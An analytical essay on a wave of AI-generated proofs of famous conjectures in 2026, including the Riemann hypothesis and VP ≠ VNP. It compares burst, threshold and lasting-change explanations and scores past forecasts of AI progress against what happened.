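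On 20 November, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and computers had since checked trillions of zeros without finding one off the critical line (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). The proof consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib organisations, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

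Alpöge first wrote that a written version of the proof would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also guessed, correctly, that most of it was unnecessary. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines. The original length is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof needs.

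The proof also took more human help than the October results. Most of OpenAI's results came from single prompts, while Alpöge used his expertise to guide Claude through months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026).

On 23 November Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Leslie Valiant's conjecture concerns two calculations on an n × n grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A computer can find the determinant with about n³ operations. The conjecture says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs establish this but do not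 show that the growth is exponential. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than the proofs show to be necessary.

The next evening OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and an equally old question about the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about N log N operations for N measurements, and nobody had improved on it since the 1960s. According to Aaronson, OpenAI lowered the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999 in October. In November it proved that the best possible exponent is 1/2 for circuits built from simple linear operations. For a million measurements, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

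### How much of the mathematics is new

According to the argument from bursts, progress depends on new ideas, so it matters whether the models produced any. Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in the October papers in *The Mathocalypse*, but he wrote this when hardly anyone had understood them. Comments from mathematicians who know the problems are more useful, though most date from the first few days and cover only a few of the results.

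**Unit distances.** In eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, one mathematician credits the model with "ingenious ideas" and with carrying them through. Jacob Tsimerman was also impressed. He had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself and failed, so at least one expert had looked in the right direction and missed the construction.

**The zeros of the zeta function.** Leech and colleagues report that one reader found "nothing much" original in the October proof. According to the paper presenting the proof, its main step combines two existing methods of comparison, although the paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. So the methods may have been mostly familiar, but experts did not know that combining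 them could prove so much. Four other papers in the release already use the result.

**Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.** The question is whether an algorithm can take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and determine whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. Many hoped to extend the result by finding a suitable formula to describe the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody found one. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula. It depends on two other new theorems from the same release, so most of the novelty may be in those.

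Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that fixing one determines the other. It says that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which almost none can. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, complains in messages printed on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) that the paper is close to unreadable. But she says that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists had tried. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Of the reactions published in the first days, hers is the clearest report of a new idea, and she is well placed to recognise a borrowed one.

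**Two problems in geometry.** In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems with almost nothing in common use his favourite trick and two papers that rely on it. The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from the study of systems that evolve over time. Sauer still calls the solutions "deeply creative".

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by Quanta Magazine, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Other specialists have begun to discuss what its new ideas might make possible. But the proof exists only as code, so it isn't yet clear which steps are new, and any judgement of its originality is provisional until people have extracted the main argument.

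On this evidence, AI has most often used a known technique where nobody had thought to use it, or pushed one further than people had managed. OpenAI's work on prime gaps also fits this pattern, since it carried out a plan that mathematicians had published in 2014. Results obtained this way can still be important. Maynard's result on long prime gaps and the cap set proof also adapted methods from other problems, and people count both as breakthroughs.

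This distinction matters for the burst argument. If models mostly recombine published techniques, they are limited by the number of possible combinations, which grows with every new paper, including their own. Moshkovitz's account suggests that they can do more than recombine. But one strange code is a construction, not a new theory like those Grothendieck built, and nobody has yet reported an AI producing such a theory.

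### If it is a burst

djbinder (2026) says in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the episode has no precedent in the history of science. Each solution also permanently removes a problem from the stock of open ones. If this progress is a burst, reasoning training was the new method, mathematics suited it unusually well because a computer can check the answers, and the models are now working through the problems that this method can solve.

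The October release looks much like such a sweep. OpenAI put about 4,000 questions to one model, mostly with one prompt each, and the model made no publishable progress on nine tenths of them. Suppose that the method could solve only 500 of the 4,000, and that each pass solved three quarters of the solvable questions still open. The first pass would solve 375, about as many as OpenAI reported. The second would solve 94 and the third 23, and the other 3,500 would stay open until someone found a different method.

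The results of late November do not fit the picture of a sweep well. In a sweep, the easier problems are solved first, so later results should be fewer and less important. These were more important than nearly everything in the October release. In seven weeks, the models also finished what they had only begun in October on three questions, going from part of the critical strip to the whole Riemann hypothesis, from an upper bound on the matrix exponent to its exact value, and from a very small improvement on the Fourier transform to the final answer.

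The models may have improved less than these results suggest. Companies announce their best results and not their failures, so a few spectacular proofs could hide a falling success rate. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from extra effort on the hardest problems. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, the Riemann proof took months of an expert's guidance, and OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the October result on the zeta function.

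### If ability has crossed a threshold

Steadily improving models can also produce a sudden rush of solutions, if many open problems are about equally hard. A small model shows how.

1. Take 4,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, so that most are close to the average and few are very easy or very hard.
2. Measure difficulty and ability on the same scale, in standard deviations from the average problem. About two thirds of the problems lie within one standard deviation of the average.
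3. Let an AI system solve every problem that is easier than its ability.
4. Start the system three standard deviations below the average problem and raise its ability by half a standard deviation every quarter.

| Quarter | Ability | Problems solved so far | Solved in this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 5 | |
| 1 | −2.5 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 91 | 66 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 267 | 176 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 635 | 368 |
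| 5 | −0.5 | 1,234 | 599 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 2,000 | 766 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2,766 | 766 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3,365 | 599 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3,733 | 368 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3,909 | 176 |

Ability rises by the same amount every quarter, but the number of new solutions grows 18-fold from the first quarter to the fourth. If the difficulties were spread evenly over the same range, the system would solve about 333 problems every quarter, with no sudden jump.

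The last column also falls from the eighth quarter on, although the system is improving as fast as ever, because few unsolved problems remain on the list. A count of solutions from a fixed list would therefore rise and fall in much the same way whether a method was exhausted or a steadily improving system had nearly finished the list.

OpenAI's 9.3% success rate in October would put its model about 1.3 standard deviations below the average problem, between the third and fourth quarters of the table. If so, most of the solutions are still to come. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on the social network Mathstodon, repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten results of August, a success rate of 2%. Going from 2% to 9.3% requires a gain of only 0.7 standard deviations, and another gain of that size would bring the rate to 28%. These numbers only illustrate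 how sensitive the rate is to small gains, because the 2% is based on a rumour and the two lists of problems were different. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another OpenAI announcement, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of problems.

The order of events supports the threshold interpretation better than any of these rates does. Models reached contest problems first, then minor Erdős problems, then about half of a set of research questions that experts had already answered, then a well-known conjecture, then problems that had been stuck for a decade, and finally some of the most famous questions in mathematics. This took 16 months. A single method applied to a fixed set of problems would not have needed to reach them in roughly that order.

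The breadth of the results also suggests that the models' general ability has improved. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results from one model in geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, cryptography and combinatorics. Bursts of progress by human mathematicians have usually stayed within one field or spread to neighbouring ones. Competing companies have also solved 3-SAT within about ten days of each other and VP ≠ VNP within a day, which would be expected if general ability had reached the necessary level at both. However, publication dates make the solutions look closer together than they were, because a company with a finished proof has a strong incentive to release it as soon as a rival does.

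The October results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI's model tried all 500, it made progress on 18% of them but on only 8% of the rest. This does not fit a single scale of difficulty, although importance is not the same as difficulty, and famous problems have larger literatures for a model to draw on. The problems that are hard for AI may differ from those that are hard for people, and if so, nobody can say in advance where the middle of the bell curve lies.

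The threshold reading also doesn't show how fast ability itself is growing. The table assumes steady growth, but faster growth would give the same counts if the problems' difficulties were more widely spread. So the rush of solutions is evidence that the models kept improving up to November 2026, but it doesn't show whether that improvement was exponential.

### If the rate has changed for good

The third possibility is about the supply of answers rather than the ability of the models. Until 2026, few people were able to work on any given question, and their time was limited. If a serious attempt at a problem now costs less than $1,000 and takes an afternoon, every new question can have one on the day somebody asks it.

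A lasting change of this kind could be much smaller than the first burst of solutions suggests. At the 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette estimated for famous conjectures, people would solve about 40 of 4,000 open problems annually. The October release solved 372, about as many as people would solve in nine years. If the model never improved and mathematicians posed 100 comparable problems a year, it would solve about nine of them immediately. People would solve 1% of the 3,628 left over from October, about 36. After the single year with 372 solutions, the total would settle at about 45 a year, up from 40.

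If 100 new problems were posed each year, a model that could solve 90% of them would add 90 solutions a year, and its output would then depend mainly on how quickly anyone could think of good questions. The long-run rate therefore depends on how much better the models become and who supplies new problems once the old ones are solved, neither of which can be determined from the events of 2026.

AI has already changed how mathematicians work. In November, Yupan Liu proved with AI's help that a quantum computer can check a proof as well by exchanging two messages as by exchanging more. Aaronson says that this would have ranked among the field's top results of the year in 2025, and that a year later the use of AI did not surprise him. AI also makes checking faster. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had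 written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models identified problems in it within hours.

AI has produced proofs faster than mathematicians have come to understand them. By 5 November mathematicians were racing to simplify these proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If new questions come mostly from people who have understood the previous answers, the work of simplifying and understanding proofs could limit the long-run rate of progress in mathematics more than the models' abilities do.

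### A test on problems chosen in advance

The three readings make different predictions, but only for a series of models tested on problems that somebody else has chosen.

| | Old problems on a fixed list | New problems of similar difficulty | Hardest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Solutions dry up with most still open | Success rate stays about the same | Little further change |
| Threshold | Solutions dry up when few are left | Success rate keeps rising | Harder each year |
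| Lasting change | Either of these | Many solved soon after somebody poses them | Either of these |

The third reading is compatible with each of the others, because even a model that had stopped improving would still answer some new questions.

Epoch AI has started to collect the necessary data. Its *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved research problems, argues that the best results prove what AI can do but leave out the "denominator", the number of interesting problems from which they came. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a second set, of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, each has a precise statement in Lean, and an AI system must prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. The fixed budget makes it possible to distinguish better models from greater spending, which the announcements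 of 2026 do not. But 68 problems could run out quickly. If the success rate on the set passes one half, as it does in the sixth quarter of the table, fewer solutions after that would not indicate a slowdown, and Epoch would need a harder set to tell whether models were still improving.

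## Forecasts compared with what happened

By December 2026, several dated forecasts about language models could be checked. Most predictions of a slowdown had failed. Predictions that extended the trend did better, but many were also wrong, usually because models improved faster than the long-run trend implied.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) argued that no known method would take language models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Ruthenis expected progress to continue, but with steeply diminishing returns in general ability.

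This forecast did worst on mathematics. Ruthenis expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", and that reports of models producing innovations on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. The proofs of 2026 contradict the second claim and count heavily against the first, though he never defined what it would mean to solve mathematics. He reasoned that models can solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data or very close to it. The models got much further than he thought possible by combining techniques that were often in the training data, even though the solutions to the open problems were not.

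Ruthenis also wrote that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". This has held up better, since models in METR's tests of November 2026 still did worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable results. He was too optimistic about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with known answers, which he mostly expected models to beat by the end of 2025. In an interview published in early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI still expected that to take until the end of the following year.

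To his credit, Ruthenis said in advance what would undermine his case: if mathematics were solved, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that "deep learning is hitting a wall", a claim that failed as a forecast of what models would be able to do. In April 2024 he published *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, and that November he declared the matter settled in *CONFIRMED*. The next month OpenAI released o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. By late 2026 the reported horizon was about 40 hours, roughly 60 times as long.

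Marcus's claim was narrower than that. By "scaling" he meant adding data and compute without fundamental changes to the design, and in Fortune (2025) he wrote that "pure scaling" might be hitting a wall. Much of the later progress did come from a different method, reasoning training. But the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, so pre-training was still improving the models too. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study that, in November 2026, still included a warning about limits to scaling. Models could keep improving by other means even if such limits are real, so a warning about one method is a poor basis for predicting a plateau.

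Marcus's own scores are much better. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he rated his 2024 forecasts as nearly all correct, and a year later he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that AGI would not arrive that year. Predictions that nothing extraordinary will happen within twelve months are usually right, and their success is little evidence of how fast progress is. The longest measured time horizon grew about sevenfold in 2025.

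Daniel Litt's forecast is easier to judge because he bet money on it. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, $750 to $250 that by March 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Those odds made sense for Litt only if he thought AI had at most a 25% chance of succeeding. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the other terms. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper, and Litt decides who has won.

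In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quoted Litt as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." He conceded in early August, within days of OpenAI's ten results. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said that no AI had yet met the bet's condition but that he expected one to very soon. If a 25% chance is spread evenly over five years, the chance of AI succeeding in the first 17 months is only about 7%.

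Litt told Be Giant that he had been wrong for two reasons. He had expected models to do mathematics more as humans do, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but they were good at a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also thought they lacked abilities that research requires. Models acquired some of these abilities easily, and they didn't need others because their vast knowledge made up for the lack.

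In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, and that he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematics once they could do software projects of that length. He judged them to be at the level of a contest problem, which The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) called obsolete by May. Models then settled famous conjectures while their measured time horizon in software was still about a week. The length of task a model could complete in one field was therefore a poor guide to when it would succeed in another.

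### Forecasts that extended the trend

METR's projection of March 2025 started from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Over the two years to late November 2026 this gives:

1. About 715 days passed after o1's release, which is 715 / 218 = 3.3 doublings.
2. The horizon should have grown 2^3.3-fold, or about tenfold, to a little over six hours.
3. The reported horizon was about 40 hours, more than six times as long.

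A doubling time of four months, close to the rate among models released since 2024, would have given about 38 hours. The method was right, but the wrong starting year produced a large error. The comparison is approximate because METR has changed its tasks twice since 2025. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed the projected six hours in February.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold, where the price of a bet serves as a probability, also underestimated progress. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) notes that a seven-month doubling time implied a time horizon of about eight hours by August 2026. Traders put a 44% chance on less than eight hours and a 15% chance on 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview already exceeded 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

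Ajeya Cotra used a faster rate. In January 2026, when the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. If the final figure is about 40 hours, her forecast will have been too low by a factor of 1.7, which is within METR's usual error for a single model.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, giving five an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

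| Area | Task given an 80% chance | Task given a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: apparently done | Match a practised expert at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
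| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, models should have completed about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August they had completed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, so her forecasts look well calibrated, if slightly cautious. She estimates that models were reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead of her expectations. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which she notes also makes them easier for AI. The wedding task requires reliability and judgement over a long, messy project, and models were still far from being able to do it.

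On 2 March 2023, before the release of GPT-4, the mathematician Olle Häggström suggested in a panel discussion that an AI might independently write a passable doctoral thesis in mathematics "within a couple of years". A computer scientist in the audience thought this preposterous and held him to the strictest reading, a deadline of 2 March 2025. Häggström readily admits in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that no AI had written such a thesis by then.

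Häggström returned to the subject in May 2026, after the mathematician Timothy Gowers had given GPT-5.5 Pro some research questions. In under two hours it produced a result that Gowers judged "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", though it relied heavily on a student's earlier ideas. Häggström considered the milestone very close, although one chapter is not a thesis. His 2023 suggestion had described the early end of the range he thought possible, so a late arrival does not refute it, but this also makes such a forecast hard to prove wrong. His new forecast is a best guess that within 6 to 12 months, or by May 2027 at the latest, any doctoral student in mathematics would be able to produce a good thesis in a week or less.

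In *Forward looking*, Chenyang An predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would write and check research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical language better than the median professional mathematician. OpenAI's October papers suggest that the prediction about writing was right, since few mathematicians could have produced even one of the best results. The prediction about checking is harder to judge, because judging it would require giving people and models the same proofs to check.

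The boldest forecasts of continued progress have been the least accurate. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that an AI smarter than any single human would probably exist by about the end of 2025, a remark Marcus quoted before making his own predictions. No such system appeared by then. Musk did not base his guess on a measured trend, and no chart of time horizons or test scores could have supported that date.

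### What groups of forecasters expected

Surveys and markets are less open to the charge of cherry-picking than individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked three groups for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3 hours among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

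The superforecasters' figure implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. They had in effect projected the long-run trend since 2019, although growth had been much faster since 2024. For longer periods, the groups expected a slowdown. The median superforecaster thought models would reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Measured to the middle of the year, the first two forecasts imply doubling times of about 11 and 21 months.

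Forecasters have sometimes expected too much. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster than the combined forecast predicted, while public concern about AI rose more slowly than predicted. One leading forecaster predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and two others predicted too much on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

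The forecasts about mathematics had larger errors. The table below uses forecasts from Manifold and from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. A Metaculus page opened by isinlor (2020) showed two of these forecasts in late 2025. The others come from Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026.

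| Event | When forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | Before July 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | Late 2025 | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| AI alone solves a Millennium problem, with the proof in a journal | Late 2025 | June 2035 | AI proof in September 2026 |
| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | December 2025 | 13% | Happened |
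| Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2035 | November 2026 |

The Metaculus forecasters gave only a one-in-four chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem before October 2028. Their date for the Riemann hypothesis should be read with more caution, because the forecast had been in the 2040s as recently as July and, as Mowshowitz points out, many users do not keep their predictions up to date. In mid-November, active forecasters probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked him the evening before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and that he advised against being sure of such things any more.

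AI did no better at forecasting its own success. When asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days, a Claude model answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

These misses are much larger than those for time horizons. METR's projection was about nine months behind events, while the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was off by about nine years. Forecasters can track time horizons from model to model, but a conjecture stays open until somebody settles it, so if ability rises steadily towards the level a problem requires, the record of solved problems gives little warning. Forecasters may also have relied on how long people had failed to solve famous problems, which is the wrong reference class if the solver is a new kind of system.

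Within about a week of the proof, traders in a real-money market raised their estimate of the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

### How much a short record can show

People retell the forecasts that went most wrong. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) collects 13 of them, from both enthusiasts and sceptics, including one of Transformer's own. Such a list doesn't show what share of all forecasts were bad. Litt's bet attracted interviews because he gave it up early, while cautious bets that are going as expected rarely get that attention. The 1% forecast for July 2025 was good, but few people had reason to mention it again.

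A better method is to check everything a forecaster has predicted. Luu does this for Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found most of them wrong as well. However, the result of such a check still depends on which forecaster is chosen, and Luu chose Zitron because he is prominent.

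The failed forecasts are also far from independent. Over the same two years, Ruthenis, Litt and the Metaculus users all underestimated what reasoning models would do in mathematics. If one unexpected success made them all wrong, their errors are closer to one failed test than to several.

Two years is also too short to test many slowdown theories. In the earlier example, a burst with an average life of five years has a 67% chance of lasting at least two more. Suppose that in late 2024 somebody thought AI was equally likely to be in such a burst or to keep progressing rapidly for decades. Two years without a slowdown should lower their probability of a burst from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 1), or about 40%, which is modest evidence that rapid progress will continue.

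It counts much more strongly against forecasts that put the slowdown within those two years, such as the single S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted. But the time horizon could still be following an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, such as 1,000 hours. At the recent pace, it would then reach the inflection point in the spring of 2028. Forecasts that extended the exponential would be very accurate until shortly before then, and would then become too high.

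The American space programme had a similar record. Carlini (2025) recalls in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that NASA's funding grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and another fourfold in the next four. Anyone who had projected rapid progress in 1961 would have been right through the Moon landings. Within five years of that peak, NASA's share of federal spending had halved. When Carlini wrote, nobody had walked on the Moon since the last landing in 1972.

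Carlini concluded in March 2025 that language models might outperform experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. Nothing since has contradicted this, but a forecast that broad was unlikely to be wrong. As a stricter test, he proposed that people who believe in a fundamental limit name something models will never do, and agree to change their minds if a model does it. The last item on his own list was producing new knowledge, which he thought might be the final barrier. He warned that this would be hard to define, because "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems.

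## How far the comparison with mathematics carries over

The burst argument uses mathematics as a guide to research on language models. This works only if mathematics is the right reference class (the set of past cases most like the one in question), AI progress depends on rare ideas as mathematics does, and those ideas come no faster than they used to. All three assumptions are open to doubt.

### Theorems or technologies

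A forecaster could compare language models with computer chips or solar panels as easily as with mathematics. The Santa Fe Institute collected the costs of 66 technologies over time, and METR plots some of them in its August note, *How much has discovery accelerated?* Many of these costs fell at a steady exponential rate for decades. The records end in 2013, so today's AI did not contribute to these declines.

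In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested a forecasting method on 53 of these technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the forecast error grows as follows:

1. Suppose that the yearly shocks are independent, with standard deviation σ, and that a forecaster estimates the average change from m years of data.
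2. Over the next τ years, the shocks add a variance of τσ².
3. The estimate of the average change has a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster multiplies that estimate by τ, which adds τ²σ²/m.
4. The total variance is σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With seven years of data and a typical shock of one doubling, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.1 one year ahead, 4.2 three years ahead and 13 seven years ahead. The size of the shock is invented. The calculation also assumes that the underlying rate never changes, so real errors would be larger.

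Moore's law is the best-known trend of this kind. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and they moved to shorter wavelengths, from 436 nanometres in the early 1980s to 13.5 in machines that entered mass production around 2019. They also replaced aluminium wiring with copper and began to build transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip. Each method had its limits, but together they produced exponential growth, as with the repeated bursts described earlier.

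Chip density grew steadily partly because it depends on many processes that engineers can improve separately. Chipmakers and their suppliers also planned years ahead, starting work on the next method before the old one reached its limit, and they kept adding researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. No single mathematical problem, including the search for long prime gaps, has received a similar growth in effort.

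Language models are more like chips than like prime gaps in these respects. Companies improve many parts of a model at once, plan its successors in advance and spend more each year. But there are reasons not to lean too heavily on the Santa Fe data:

- People tend to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded, so the collection probably makes steady progress look more common than it is.
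- The records show the cost of something people could already make. Their closest counterpart in AI is therefore the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score, not the growth of new abilities.
- One measure can stall while another keeps rising. The clock speed of processors levelled off in the mid-2000s, although the number of transistors kept growing.
- AI is improving much faster. Fifty years of Moore's law amount to 25 doublings, which a 13-fold yearly gain would complete in about seven years. If physical limits end such trends, rather than the passing of time, AI could reach its limits much sooner.

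The use of mathematics as a reference class also depends on what counts as mathematical progress. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes a "checklist model", in which progress means proving the problems people have listed as major, from a model in which progress is open-ended and its aims keep changing. The evidence for bursts in mathematics comes mostly from checklists, as does most of the evidence for exponential growth in AI, since a benchmark is also a checklist. Neither body of evidence is much help in estimating the speed of open-ended progress in either field.

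### What money and quick tests can buy

Williamson describes research mathematics as one of the slowest human activities, in which people may work on a problem for decades without clear signs that they are heading the right way. AI developers, by contrast, can train a larger model while they wait for an idea, and use a scaling law to predict how much its error will fall, though each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last.

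They can also test many small ideas quickly, which makes progress more regular. Suppose one idea in 200 works. A group that tests ten a week finds an average of 2.6 good ideas a year, with a typical deviation of 1.6, or 62%. A group that tests 1,000 a week finds 260, with a typical deviation of 16, or 6%. Progress is then smooth, as long as good ideas don't run out and enough of them are large enough to matter.

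Some mathematics can now also be done quickly and with more feedback. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, and a computer can check any proof written in Lean. Mathematics progressed in bursts when people worked slowly and had little feedback, so that history may be a poor guide even to the future of mathematics.

### Open-ended research

Quick tests work only on tasks whose results can be scored. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly. But the search for a fundamentally new method is open-ended, and if models are weak at such work, people will still have to supply the biggest ideas.

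Much of the evidence comes from an experiment with two AI research papers that were not yet public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each paper to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

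The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviews pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the two questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

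Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research tasks with clear scores, and Opus 4.8 was about 84% as efficient as the best human expert on each task. The uncertainty is wide, but the contrast with the rejected papers supports the claim of a gap.

It is less clear that the gap is growing. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test without showing the models their scores or how the scoring worked. This cut the efficiency of Opus 5.0 to 49% of its usual level and that of Opus 4.5, an older model, to 40%. If the gap were growing, the newer model should have lost more efficiency, but it lost less. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance, though, and a task with a hidden score is still much better defined than an open research question.

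### Whether a missing idea means a long wait

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that human-level AI may not be far off even if language models can't get there without another large idea. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Applying Lindy's law to these dates, he expects another idea as important as the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He expects one as important as deep learning in 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

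Using Lindy's law to predict the next breakthrough is doubtful. The law makes the expected wait equal to the time since the last breakthrough, so in 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given even odds of a comparable breakthrough within a year. It predicts the shortest wait just after a breakthrough, for no clear reason.

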